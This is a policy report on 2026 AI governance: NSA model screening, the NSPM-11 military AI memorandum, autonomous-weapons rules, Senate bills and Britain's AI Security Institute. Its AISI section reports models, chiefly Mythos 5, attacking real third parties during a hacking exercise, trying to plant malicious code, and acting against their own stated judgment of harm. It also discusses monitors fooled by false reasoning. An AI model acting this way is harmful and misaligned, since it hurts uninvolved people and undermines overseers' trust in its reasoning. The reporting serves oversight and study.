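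Secrecy is harder to justify for the rules of a voluntary program than for the benchmark, because a hacker can't use the rules to learn which flaws to exploit. The White House could argue that companies negotiate more freely in private, or that spies could use a list of participants to work out where to look for unreleased models, but neither is a reason to keep the program's legal basis from the public.

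### Secrecy and publication

The government has strong reasons to keep the benchmark itself secret. Hickok (2026), a critic of the order, accepts in *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order* that classifying the benchmark prevents adversaries from working out which exploits the government can and can't detect. Published test questions also lose their value, because developers can train a model on them, deliberately or by accident. And criminals could use a detailed report on what a new model can break to choose which model to steal or misuse, and which systems to attack before their owners repair them.

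The NSA also has abilities that a standards body lacks. Its staff break into foreign networks and defend the government's most sensitive ones. They know which methods hostile states use and which flaws matter in practice, and they can test a model against realistic targets without revealing the targets. A civilian center with $10 million a year and no permanent director would struggle to match this. If Mythos and its successors are as dangerous as Anthropic believed when it held back the release, it would be odd not to have the government's best hackers test them.

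The agency's expertise comes with a conflict of interest, however. The NSA uses software flaws to spy, so it has a reason to leave some of them unrepaired, and section 3 could give it early access to AI models that find thousands of flaws. The NSA has also failed to keep its own tools secure. In 2017 an anonymous group published an NSA tool for breaking into Windows computers, and weeks later the WannaCry attack used it to disrupt British hospitals. The Congressional Research Service also warns that collecting sensitive details about models and cyber threats in federal systems would create a target for malicious actors.

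Advocates of publication also worry about undetected mistakes. Under the order, the NSA director sets the standard and decides which models meet it. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that no outside expert is in a position to catch an error. Hickok contrasts this with drug approvals and vehicle safety, where the government publishes its criteria, and courts, journalists or independent experts can eventually review the records.

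Published results would also give people who disagree about AI the same facts to argue from. Congress is deciding whether to make testing compulsory, and hospitals and foreign governments are deciding which models to trust. Without CAISI's reports, they depend more on what the labs say about themselves. The Federation of American Scientists complains in *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) that safety claims rest entirely on tests that companies run themselves or pay vendors of their choice to run. Much of what the public knows about the summer's incidents also comes from the companies involved, which chose what to disclose.

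The case for secrecy is strongest for test questions, working exploits and unrepaired flaws. It doesn't justify withholding every result about every American model indefinitely. Security researchers commonly give a software maker a fixed period, often 90 days, to repair a flaw before they publish it. The government could similarly say soon after a release whether a model passed the threshold, then publish fuller scores once defenders had caught up. The July report on Kimi K3 did much of this, giving results and describing the tests without explaining how to carry out an attack.

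The Federation of American Scientists proposes a compromise for the parts of the testing that must stay classified. Federally funded research centers such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, which already have secure buildings and cleared staff, would check the NSA's evaluations, while NIST would publish the criteria for choosing trusted partners. These centers take no money from AI developers, so they have no stake in whether a particular model receives the label. But the centers the group names already work under contract to the Pentagon, which includes the NSA. They would be better placed to find a technical error in the benchmark than to tell their main customer that it was testing for the wrong danger.

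## The 2026 presidential memorandum on AI in military and intelligence agencies

Trump signed a memorandum on the government's own use of AI three days after Executive Order 14409 put the NSA in charge of screening new models. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), dated June 5, directs military and intelligence agencies to make frontier models available to their staff "without delay" and sets terms for the companies that supply the models. It also rescinds NSM-25, President Biden's memorandum of October 24, 2024, on the same subject. According to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026), NSM-25 burdened agencies with "ideological mandates" and left the military dependent on single vendors.

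Both presidents treated AI as a competition the country could lose. NSM-25, reproduced in AGORA's *National Security Memorandum on AI* (2024), warned that the government risked "losing ground to strategic competitors" if it moved too slowly. It told agencies to buy AI faster and to help protect American labs from foreign spies. NSPM-11 repeats both instructions and differs mostly in its precautions.

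| | NSM-25 (October 2024) | NSPM-11 (June 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Who tests models | The civilian AI Safety Institute leads voluntary tests before release. The NSA runs classified tests for hacking, and the Energy Department tests for nuclear risks. | Agencies test the systems they use. The Pentagon, through the NSA, and the Director of National Intelligence write standard methods. |
| Barred uses | A companion framework lists prohibited uses. | Censorship, embedding ideological bias, and unauthorized or unlawful surveillance |
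| Reports | Yearly reports to the president on test results and on each agency's work, and a yearly inventory of high-impact uses | Written notice of each waiver to two White House advisers, with other reporting left to later guidance |
| Catastrophic risk | Tests for help with cyberattacks and biological or chemical weapons, and for harmful autonomous behavior | No mention of these weapons, but a requirement that systems be controllable |

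Biden's memorandum directed the AI Safety Institute to test models for dangers to the public, and expressly left tests of the government's own systems to the agencies using them. NSPM-11 cancelled the instruction to the institute but did not transfer its work to the Pentagon, because NSPM-11 deals only with the government's own systems. The June executive order replaced the part of the instruction that covered hacking. Neither document replaced the instruction to test whether a model could "autonomously carry out malicious behavior" or automate the development of other dangerous models. Trump addressed NSPM-11 to fifteen officials, who do not include the Secretary of Commerce, whose department houses CAISI.

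A lapsed duty is one sign of displacement. But most of NSM-25's deadlines fell after Trump took office, so carrying out much of it depended on an administration that disliked it. The comparison is between two sets of instructions, so it is weaker evidence of what either government did.

Biden's list of prohibited uses had more immediate effect, because his administration published the framework on the same day as the memorandum. Its prohibitions included removing humans from decisions to use nuclear weapons and tracking people solely because they had exercised their constitutional rights. NSPM-11 rescinds NSM-25 "and associated guidance", which on a plain reading includes the framework. NSPM-11's own bar on unlawful surveillance mostly repeats existing law, so it leaves open Anthropic's question about records that agencies can lawfully buy. EPIC, an American privacy group, says in *White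 House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026) that the memorandum "pays lip service" to civil liberties. The memorandum's classified annex could contain stricter limits.

### Who can switch a system off

The main new rule requires agencies to ensure, through contracts or other means, that "no commercial entity or adversary" can prevent the use of an AI system the military depends on, disable or degrade it, or materially modify it without the government's knowledge and approval. The rule covers what a company is able to do, so a vendor with a remote off switch would violate it even if the vendor never used the switch.

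The Pentagon had already argued for this rule in its dispute with Anthropic. An enemy who breaks into a vendor's network could also target a switch that the vendor holds. The rule would have changed little for Anthropic technically, since Judge Lin found that the company could not access its models once they were on military systems.

It is less clear whether the rule covers restrictions already in a model when the government receives it. A model trained to refuse questions about nerve agents does "prevent" one use, but the government accepted the model in that condition. The fact sheet mentions only disabling, degrading and modifying, which suggests that the White House was thinking mainly of changes after delivery. An agency seeking a broader reading could cite the Anthropic case, in which the D.C. Circuit interpreted similar verbs in a statute very broadly.

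The rule also makes dangerous flaws harder to fix, because a lab that discovers one in its model must persuade the government before it withdraws or repairs the military version. That should be easy when the repair only makes the system work better, but it would be much harder in wartime if the repair removed a capability commanders relied on. The memorandum does not require a lab to report such a flaw, or an agency to act on it.

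To enforce the policy, agency heads must, as far as the law permits, end the contracts and subcontracts of companies that have "repeatedly demonstrated a pattern of conduct" inconsistent with it. They can terminate for convenience, where the government pays for work already done, or for default, which treats the company as having broken the contract and can make it liable for the cost of a replacement. The government could already do both, but NSPM-11 makes termination mandatory. It does not specify how many incidents make a pattern or give the company a hearing. The policy is also broad enough that a company could violate it by embedding "ideological bias" in a model as well as by keeping a kill switch. In *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI* (2026), the law firm Crowell & Moring advises contractors that it expects the policy's main headings to become contract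 requirements.

Agencies may grant waivers of up to a year for operational needs, testing, sharing intelligence about threats and other critical work. The agency head must report each waiver in writing within 30 days to the president's science adviser and national security adviser, but Congress gets no notice. The waivers make the rule more workable, because an agency can keep using, or at least keep testing, a model it has no good substitute for. They also mean that one company could lose its contract for conduct that has no consequences for another, depending on how badly an agency wants the product.

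### Controllable by whom

NSPM-11 requires AI systems to be designed to be "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable", and defines each term. A reliable system performs as required, without failure, under given conditions. A robust system maintains its performance in varied conditions, including ones it was not intended for. Steerability is the ability to shape a system's "internal behavior" so that it pursues a given set of objectives. Controllability is the ability to monitor what a system does and "take corrective action as needed".

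The memorandum's definition of controllability is close to that of safety researchers, who also want people to be able to see what a system is doing and to stop or correct it. But safety researchers usually also ask the harder question of whether this still works when the system resists, for example by behaving well only during tests or by hiding what it is doing. A strict reading of the definition could cover such resistance, since nobody can correct a system that evades monitoring, but the memorandum does not direct agencies to test for it. It does order them to prioritize research on all four properties if Congress provides the money, which would bring a real part of the safety agenda into their work.

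Safety researchers and the White House mean different things by steerability. Safety researchers want a model to pursue the aims people give it, because they fear a model with aims of its own. The White House definition doesn't limit who sets the objectives or what they are. In his essay in *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right*, published by the Council on Foreign Relations, Vinh Nguyen, who was the NSA's first chief responsible AI officer, describes the standard as "steerable to the commander's intent". A perfectly steerable model would help a commander carry out an unlawful order as readily as a lawful one.

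The memorandum addresses that danger by holding commanders responsible for lawful use. Armies already work this way, and it has the advantage that a court can try a commander but not a model. But armies also rely on subordinates who can refuse an unlawful order, and a fully obedient model does a subordinate's work without that check. Safety researchers disagree about whether a model should ever refuse its operators, since a model that overrides people for good reasons might also do so for bad ones.

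A model can meet the memorandum's definition of robustness by behaving in the wrong way. The Claude models that broke into real systems during the cybersecurity tests of summer 2026 would have done well under that definition, because they kept up their performance outside the intended conditions. A safety researcher would have wanted them to notice the change and stop. The controllability requirement would have helped if someone had been watching closely enough to intervene.

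### Does borrowed safety language lower the standard?

A year before the memorandum, Khlaaf and Myers West (2025) of the AI Now Institute argued in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* that this kind of vocabulary can weaken military safety. They begin with Chauncey Starr, a Manhattan Project engineer who later devised some of the first methods of risk analysis for nuclear power. Starr held that engineers can estimate a risk but that society must decide how much of it to accept. That decision sets a risk threshold, a level of danger above which somebody has to act. For nuclear power, he proposed an upper limit of 100 deaths a year per million people and a far lower target for designers. Under the Pentagon's own safety standard, MIL-STD-882, engineers similarly eliminate hazards where they can, reduce the rest, and compare what remains with defined levels of acceptable risk.

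Nobody has agreed on such thresholds for AI, and Khlaaf and Myers West argue that labs and AI safety organizations have filled this gap. In their account, these groups cite a race with China and speculative existential risks to justify rapid adoption. They also use engineering terms more loosely, such as "safety case", a documented argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. They use "safety" to mean that a model follows human intentions, whereas an engineer would mean that the system does not cause harm. Khlaaf and Myers West call this "safety revisionism". An officer who hears that a model has passed its safety tests may assume that it meets a standard like the one for missiles, even though nobody has measured how often it fails. A policy meant to keep the United States ahead would then weaken it by sending unreliable systems into battle with flaws that enemies could exploit.

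Khlaaf and Myers West also reject the common reply that AI need only do as well as the average person. AI fails differently and less predictably than people do, so they think an average score is a poor measure of the danger. Their argument is strong for weapons, where one rare error can kill many people, but weaker for paperwork, where someone can check the result.

NSPM-11 supports part of this argument. It requires reliability without setting a maximum failure rate. Its definition of reliability is almost the same as one that NIST's 2023 risk framework for AI took from an international standard, but it omits the words "for a given time interval". Engineers use that interval to state a failure rate, such as one failure in a thousand hours, and a threshold cannot be set without such a rate. However, the memorandum leaves MIL-STD-882 in place. NSM-25 had no numerical thresholds either, and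 called only for "sufficient test and evaluation practices" in high-impact uses. It is hard to show that NSPM-11 lowered a standard set by NSM-25.

The paper's account of who is responsible fits the memorandum less well. NSPM-11 doesn't mention existential risk or use the word "safety". In the Anthropic dispute, a lab that has long warned about catastrophic risk urged caution about autonomous weapons. Competition with China and distrust of vendors were enough to justify speed without any help from safety advocates.

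Cuts to the staff who apply military standards have damaged those standards most clearly. In May 2025 Hegseth ordered a cut from 126 civilian positions to 30 at the office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, which checks whether weapons work in realistic conditions, according to Defense News' *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight*. He said the change would save $300 million a year and improve "lethality, readiness, and efficiency". Staffing later recovered in part, but the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates federal agencies for Congress, warned that the testing office would struggle to oversee testing if the shortages continued. The cuts did not depend on borrowed safety language. NSPM-11, issued a year after the order, promises "rigorous" testing, which will be hard to deliver without enough testers.

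*The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (Eisner, 2026) describes an October GAO report in which officials said that AI projects do not always closely follow the Pentagon's guidelines. The projects GAO surveyed included weapons that recognize targets. Khlaaf and Myers West are probably right that the military is adopting AI faster than it can show that the systems meet its standards, though the missing testers seem a more direct cause than the vocabulary.

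Michael Horowitz, the other Council on Foreign Relations contributor, worked on emerging capabilities at the Pentagon under Biden and sees "more continuity than change" in the memorandum. Both presidents made humans responsible for what AI does, which he thinks is right. He mainly doubts whether this White House will do what the memorandum says, since accountability works only if the people enforcing it respect the courts and Congress. Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) sees a "decisive shift" towards putting speed before governance. Outside the administration, people's views on AI safeguards did not reliably determine whether they supported the memorandum. Rocco, in *White House National Security AI Memorandum Takes Meaningful Steps*, welcomed it on behalf of the advocacy group ARI, while Senator Elizabeth Warren demanded hearings on whether the rush left Americans exposed,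 according to The Next Web's *Trump orders the military to adopt AI faster, protect models from China*.

Horowitz is mostly right about the chain of command and about buying commercial models, which Biden also wanted to speed up. The loss of the list of prohibited uses and the yearly inventory is evidence against his view. So is the change to civilian testing for catastrophic risk, although it falls largely outside his subject, which was policy for national security agencies.

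### The revision of Directive 3000.09

Four of the memorandum's tasks were due within 90 days, by September 3, and seven within 120 days, by October 3. Several were unlikely to produce much public material, because the annex is classified and White House officials review the new testing methods and the strategy for managing AI risk before any publication. The revision of Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons, is easier to check because the department published the earlier versions.

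Ashton Carter, then deputy defense secretary, issued the policy in November 2012, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer*. The current version, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), took effect on January 25, 2023. Horowitz, who presented the revision to reporters, called it "not a major policy change" (Breaking Defense, 2023). The policy governs weapons that, once activated, can select and attack targets without further action by an operator. Horowitz (2025) explains in *Autonomous Weapon Systems* that it requires senior officials to review some kinds of autonomous weapon but does not require a human to approve each attack, although many people believe it does. Its other requirements include testing and a way for people to intervene if a weapon starts to behave in unintended ways, according to AGORA's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon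 systems")* (2023).

NSPM-11 orders a yearly review of the directive, which previously had no fixed review schedule, according to *Defining Autonomy* by CSIS, a Washington think tank. CSIS wants the revised definition to cover the whole chain of software from finding a target to striking it. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, prefers to update the existing definitions. The choice matters for frontier models because a policy written for weapons may not cover a language model that proposes targets for an officer to approve, even if the officer has only a few seconds to disagree.

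As far as the public record shows, the Pentagon had not issued the revised directive by early December, three months after the deadline. It may have finished a version without releasing it. The 2023 rules remain the policy until a replacement takes effect.

Officials are designing the organization that will use autonomous weapons before the public has seen the rules it will work under. On September 30 Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command to bring the military's scattered drone programs under one four-star headquarters. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports that a memo of November 30 calls for the department to choose a commander by January 7 and for the command to begin operating by October 1, 2027. A new combatant command needs authorization from Congress, but the memo says that if legislation does not come,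 the defense secretary "can delegate available authorities as necessary".

### What the Senate has proposed

Congress could put the main rules into law so that a defense secretary could not revise them alone. Five days after Trump signed the memorandum, the Senate Armed Services Committee finished a draft of the annual defense bill that would do some of this. Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) reports that the text would make the directive's review process a legal requirement and clarify the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment". Operators would have to be able to supervise a system, stop it and take manual control, and the system would have to keep records of how it chose its targets. The bill would also forbid using AI to decide on a nuclear launch and create a repository of failures, unintended behavior and near misses.

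Two leading Democrats had written most of this language, and the committee's Republican majority accepted it. The same text urges the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the technology, so the committee treated safeguards and rapid adoption as compatible. The text would assign much of the testing to the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, whose budget the Pentagon had asked to cut by two-thirds.

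A separate Senate bill in October, the Insider Threat Reporting and Security Guidance Act of 2026, from Republican Jim Banks and Democrat Kirsten Gillibrand, would give the defense secretary 180 days to write reporting rules for AI contractors with deals worth $100 million or more. According to *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight* (Vincent, 2026), the companies would have to disclose who has access to their model weights, any sabotage or theft, and past cases in which a model evaded its safeguards or acted without prompting. They would have to report serious security incidents, such as stolen weights, within 72 hours of discovery, and dangerous flaws or worrying model behavior within seven days of finding that the problem was material. Every 90 days, they would have to certify that their information was still accurate.

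The bill would fill a gap in NSPM-11, which stops a lab from changing a fielded model without approval but does not require it to tell the government what has gone wrong. Banks described the bill as a defense against insider threats and foreign theft, while Gillibrand warned of "catastrophic consequences for our national security" if the Pentagon deployed powerful AI without guardrails. The bill is also a clear attempt at absorption, since it would put both kinds of incident under one reporting duty and treat a model that escapes its controls somewhat as security agencies treat an untrustworthy employee. This idea is narrower than loss of control over a superintelligence, but a counterintelligence officer can act on it.

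The reports would go to the Pentagon, so outside researchers might learn nothing from them. Much would also depend on whether the rules counted a contract's ceiling or the money committed, which was far smaller at first in the 2025 contracts.

The bill was still a proposal on October 8, when DefenseScoop described it, and there has been no known vote on it since. If Congress does not pass it before the current term ends on January 3, 2027, the sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

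## Britain's change from an AI Safety Institute to an AI Security Institute

On February 14, 2025, Britain's technology secretary, Peter Kyle, told the Munich Security Conference that he was renaming the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute (AISI). Rishi Sunak's government had founded it in November 2023 to test advanced models and study their dangers. The US Commerce Department also removed "safety" from its testing institute's name, four months after Britain did. The British institute kept studying loss of control under its new name and expanded that research. By November 2026 its directors were warning the prime minister that current safety methods might not work on more powerful systems.

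### What Kyle changed

The institute would concentrate on serious risks "with security implications", according to the UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*. These included chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse images. The institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. A new criminal misuse team would work with the Home Office, Britain's interior ministry. The institute would also assess frontier models with the Ministry of Defence's science laboratory and draw on the National Cyber Security Centre, part of the signals intelligence agency GCHQ.

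In the same announcement, Kyle said that the institute's work "won't change", and its chair, Ian Hogarth, said it had focused on security from the start. In *Remarks made by Technology Secretary Peter Kyle at the Munich Security Conference*, Kyle said that the new name matched what most people would expect of such a body, and that its staff were scientists and should not be deciding what counts as bias. Ten days later, Kyle (2025) told Chi Onwurah, chair of the House of Commons science committee, that his department would deal with bias through other programs.

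He may also have had Washington in mind, though he did not give this as a reason. He spoke days after JD Vance's speech in Paris, and his remark about free speech echoed a common complaint of the American right.

Kyle kept loss of control in the institute's mandate, whereas the American announcement that June did not mention it. He told the Munich audience that losing control of advanced AI "would be catastrophic" and wrote to Onwurah that some risks might come "from the models themselves". He described this as a danger to the British people and their way of life but asked for no exceptional powers. Companies would still submit their models voluntarily, and he promised that testing would not be a barrier to selling them.

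Civil society groups objected to the subjects Kyle had dropped and to the new military partner. A critic quoted in UKAuthority's *AI Safety Institute becomes AI Security Institute* was "deeply concerned" about the exclusion of bias and feared that the government would neglect AI's effects on inequality, jobs and the environment. AI Now took the defense partnership as a sign that Britain was turning to military uses of frontier AI, and warned that security flaws in the models could themselves endanger the country. Alignment researchers are not known to have protested in the same way. Kyle had kept alignment as part of the institute's work, and the institute employed some of them.

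The institute probably dropped little existing research on bias when it was renamed, since none of the posts it lists from the year before is mainly about bias. It also kept studying some of AI's effects on society, publishing work on chatbots and voters in September 2025 and on productivity at work in February 2026.

### Money, staff and research before and after

| | Before the renaming | Afterward |
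|---|---|---|
| Funding | £100 million in 2023 to start its predecessor, a task force | £66 million a year, then £240 million over four years |
| Technical staff | More than 30 researchers in May 2024 | More than 100 by June 2026 |
| Posts mainly about alignment or loss of control | 1 or 2 of 25, from February 2024 to February 2025 | About 18 of 72, from March 2025 to October 2026 |
| Grants to outside researchers | Up to £200,000 each for work on AI's risks to society | £27 million for alignment and £5 million for AI security |

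The budget has held roughly steady since the renaming. AISI reports funding of £66 million a year. In June 2025 the government set aside another £240 million for the institute as part of a £2 billion AI plan, according to Civil Service World's *Spending Review*. Highways Magazine reports that the £2 billion covers the four financial years from 2026-27. The institute's share therefore averages £60 million a year, and inflation will reduce its value. The £100 million from 2023 was start-up money for the task force, so it isn't a baseline for judging whether the renaming changed the yearly budget.

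The institute's technical staff has more than tripled since May 2024, but the new name explains little of that growth. The institute was already hiring quickly before the change, and had taken on 23 researchers in the few months before February 2024.

The count of posts is rough, based on titles and summaries, but the difference is large. In August 2024 the institute announced plans to sketch safety cases for models more advanced than any that existed then, focusing on loss of control. It did much more work on loss of control under its new name. In March 2025, less than a month after Kyle's speech, it set out an approach to technical solutions for both misuse and loss of control. It later published a test of whether models can copy themselves to other computers, and software for experiments on restraining a model that its operators don't trust.

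The institute also began testing models for alignment, which it defines as whether a model "reliably acts as intended", including by respecting limits (AISI, 2026). AISI's *Investigating models for misalignment* describes such tests on three Claude models, one of which Anthropic had not yet released. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) developed methods for testing whether a model would sabotage safety research. For *Loss of Oversight*, published in May 2026, Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues interviewed 25 experts about how AI systems may become harder to audit, monitor and investigate.

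Ordinary crime was the main subject that Kyle added, but only three or four posts since the renaming deal mainly with it. The team that works with the Home Office may have good reason to publish less. Some of the growth in loss-of-control research would probably have happened without the renaming, because researchers had much more misbehavior to study in models that work alone for hours than in the chatbots of 2024.

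The institute also funds alignment research outside government through its Alignment Project, launched in July 2025. In February 2026 AISI announced the first 60 projects and said that new partners had brought total funding to £27 million. That equals about two-fifths of the institute's yearly budget, though partners supply part of the money. It is also more than five times the £5 million Challenge Fund, which the UK government started after the renaming to support research on AI security, such as preventing misuse.

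The UK government's *AI Security Institute Frontier AI Trends Report factsheet* lists the Alignment Project among the institute's key actions, along with testing and coordination with national security agencies. British officials funded research on whether AI systems will do what people intend and counted it as security work. Judging by budgets, the institute absorbed safety research into its security work without narrowing it much.

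### An investigation of its own failed test

In July 2026, during a hacking exercise run by the institute, Anthropic's Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a real software project. A human maintainer spotted the code and rejected it. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, released a week after the institute's security team noticed the problem, the institute ran the exercise 122 times with seven models. In ten runs, a model acted against real people or organizations that had no part in the exercise. Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 such actions that the institute counted.

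AISI accepted part of the blame. It had deliberately given the models internet access, had no monitoring designed to watch the test in real time, and had not reconsidered these choices quickly enough as models improved. In some runs, mistaken instructions had also led the model to treat the task as impossible to finish by permitted means.

This first disclosure is fairly weak evidence of openness, because outsiders had already seen the code and the institute had to warn the people affected. The investigation it published on October 23 is stronger evidence, since the incident was already public and the institute could have published nothing more.

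*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulation that recreated the situation. On long tasks, a model works from a summary of its earlier steps. Just before the attack, the researchers edited this summary to add up to 16 pieces of information suggesting that the maintainer was a real person unrelated to the test. After about four additions, Mythos 5 usually answered, when asked directly, that an attack would harm a real person and was outside the exercise. But with all 16, it still attacked in every sample. When the researchers also added a section telling it not to attack, it did so in 3 of 25 samples.

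Six of the seven models in the comparison, from both Anthropic and OpenAI, often attacked in situations where they said an attack would do harm. Depending on the model, 11% to 57% of the attacking runs contained explicit reasoning about harm to real people. Mythos 5 also gave poor reasons for believing its targets were simulated. For instance, it took a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant as a sign that the maintainer was an AI, although many human programmers keep such files.

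These findings matter for loss of control because developers partly rely on monitors that read a model's reasoning, and a monitor may accept a false excuse. They also suggest that asking a model what it thinks is right is a poor way to predict what it will do. The researchers could not determine whether Anthropic's training had caused the gap between what the model said and what it did. They left GPT-6 Astra out of these comparisons because it suspected a simulation too often for the results to be reliable.

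The episode doesn't show that the institute would publish over a company's objections. Although the attention was probably unwelcome to both, the institute and Anthropic had shared their findings, and Anthropic published *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) on the same day as the institute. A post from September 28 is slightly stronger evidence. In it, the institute reported that GPT-6 Astra carried out unauthorized attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models had. The post appeared less than four weeks after OpenAI released the model, but it is not publicly known whether OpenAI objected.

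Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the safety lab Apollo Research, told Scientific American that the experiment was "good science and reasonable practice" and that the institute was right to disclose what had happened. Ciaran Martin, the first head of the NCSC, criticized the lack of monitoring at AISI and at the companies with similar accidents, saying, "You just don't test without monitoring." Ordinary security practice would have helped, and the institute's own security staff caught the problem. The institute has asked METR, an independent organization that evaluates AI models, to review the incident.

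### Why loss of control stayed on the agenda

One possible explanation is that the institute belongs to a civilian department, where researchers normally publish their work unless there is a reason to keep it secret. It was part of the science and technology department until July 2026, when Andy Burnham, the new prime minister, abolished it. The government moved the institute to the Cabinet Office, which serves the prime minister, according to its *Machinery of government changes fact sheet*. Ball (2026) worried in *Burnham's First Week Redraws the Map of UK Tech Governance* that Burnham had spread AI policy across too many departments, but the institute kept publishing after the move.

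Housing the institute in a civilian department may help, but it is not enough. CAISI is also in a civilian department, and the White House still told it to stop publishing its evaluations of frontier models.

There is better evidence that technical staff mattered. Geoffrey Irving, who had worked on alignment at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, was the institute's chief scientist by October 2024, and the institute had planned research on loss of control before it was renamed. So people who cared about the subject already worked there when Kyle gave his speech, and they had the money to hire more. CAISI had far less money and kept losing its directors. An experiment like the October one requires people who can build a convincing simulation and read thousands of pages of a model's reasoning, and few governments employ such people.

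However, staff can't publish for long against the wishes of ministers, and British ministers wanted this work. Jade Leung was both the institute's chief technology officer and the prime minister's adviser on AI until the end of September 2026, when she moved to part-time posts, including vice-chair of the institute (Cabinet Office, *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute*, 2026). On November 29 the institute's directors, de Zoete and Burnikell, warned Burnham in *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (2026) that current safety methods have "significant limitations" and that there is no reliable proof they will work for more powerful systems (The Straits Times, *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*, 2026).

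Burnham's office published the letter the next day, and that day he also told a parliamentary committee that nations must agree that humans will always keep control of AI (Prime Minister's Office, *We need to draw a line in the sand*, 2026). He wants the G20 countries to reach an agreement in 2027. Kyle had spoken in Munich mainly about risks to Britain, but Burnham was speaking on behalf of humanity, which makes his claim an attempt at macrosecuritization. Its audience, the other G20 governments, has not yet accepted it.

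The institute has published on loss of control despite its ties to the intelligence agencies. Adam Beaumont, formerly GCHQ's chief AI officer, was its director in December 2025, when it released a report on trends across more than 30 frontier systems. Its advisory board includes national security leaders and the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio. The ties may well have helped, since officials who trust the institute with secrets have less reason to set up a rival, but there is no direct evidence of this. They may also keep some findings from being published. Kyle said in Munich that Britain would share with its allies test results that it could not discuss publicly, so the published work does not cover everything the institute knows, especially about weapons.

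Technical staff and political support are therefore the best-supported explanations, although a comparison of two countries cannot separate their effects from those of other differences between Britain and the United States. The British case also provides little evidence of what an intelligence agency would do with the same mandate, because the institute that Kyle renamed and gave new partners was a civilian research body. Trump gave the job of classifying frontier models to the NSA, which is an intelligence agency.

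The institute also depends on companies for access to their models. In September 2026 Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 without sending it to the institute first. *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute* (Jones, 2026) reports that this was the first time the company had done so. Anthropic said that only American organizations could use the model at first and that it was working with the US government to widen access. That explanation and the institute's October investigation, which includes results for Mythos 5.1, suggest that Anthropic was not punishing the institute for its embarrassing disclosure about Mythos 5 a month earlier. *The UK's AI Security Institute* (Taylor, 2026) describes the institute as "treading a delicate path" while calls for regulation grow louder. As long as access is voluntary, the institute has a reason to stay on good terms with the companies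 it criticizes, and the US government can restrict which models it receives.

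## How civilian safety advocates reach decision-makers under national security rules

Before 2025, safety advocates reached the US government mainly through unclassified jobs and meetings. They worked as fellows in congressional offices, wrote think tank papers, advised the White House and helped the AI Safety Institute plan its work. The Trump administration dropped many of these advisers. By the end of 2026, much of the government's evidence about frontier models had also moved to agencies that share it only with people with security clearances and the companies that build the models.

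### The routes before 2025

The Horizon Institute for Public Service, a nonprofit, placed specialists in AI and biotechnology as fellows in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks for up to two years. An office that could not afford an AI expert could get one free. Much of Horizon's money came from Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), a foundation funded by Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. Politico reported in October 2023 that critics thought the fellows drew attention to distant catastrophes at the expense of present harms. Horizon answered that it did not tell its fellows what to recommend.

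Open Philanthropy also gave $55 million to start Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology in 2019. Its founding director, Jason Matheny, later worked in the Biden White House and then ran RAND, a research organization with long ties to the Pentagon. In December 2023, Politico reported that RAND had helped draft Biden's executive order on AI. Some people worried about catastrophic risk were therefore already framing their work in terms of national security well before Trump returned to office.

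In late 2023 Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, held nine "AI Insight Forums", which were unclassified but closed to the public. Yoshua Bengio and Malo Bourgon, who runs the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, gave statements to the one on "doomsday scenarios". In April 2024 the Commerce Department hired a safety advocate, Paul Christiano, as head of AI safety at its AI Safety Institute. He had worked on alignment at OpenAI and then founded a nonprofit to study it. The institute also set up a consortium in which more than 200 companies, universities and nonprofits could help develop guidance.

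All of this depended on officials who wanted the advice, and much of it on a single foundation. That made it easy to undo.

### Losses from politics and losses from secrecy

In January 2025 the Department of Homeland Security ended all memberships of its advisory committees, including a board on AI safety and security where the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic had sat with civil rights leaders. That March, Wired reported that NIST had removed AI safety from the work it expected of the consortium's members and asked them to reduce "ideological bias" in models. In both cases a new government was removing its predecessor's advisers and priorities, as new governments often do, without making anything secret.

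David Sacks, the White House AI adviser, attacked the advocates' motives. In October 2025 he responded to an essay on AI risk by Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark, accusing the company of "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering", meaning that it exaggerated dangers to win rules that smaller competitors could not afford to follow. The charge had some basis, since large companies can absorb compliance costs more easily, and Moskovitz, who funded many of the advocates, had also invested in Anthropic. But researchers with no product to sell had warned of the same dangers years before the company existed. A week later Dario Amodei published a statement stressing how much Anthropic and the administration agreed on, including Anthropic's work for the Pentagon.

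One way to separate the two kinds of loss is to check whether the government's allies lost access too. The 2026 halt on CAISI's evaluations of frontier models also cut off access for Senator Budd, a Republican who supported the NSA's role. A classified threshold likewise excludes an uncleared analyst at a conservative think tank as completely as a former Biden adviser. The losses of early 2025, by contrast, fell on people and subjects the new administration disliked.

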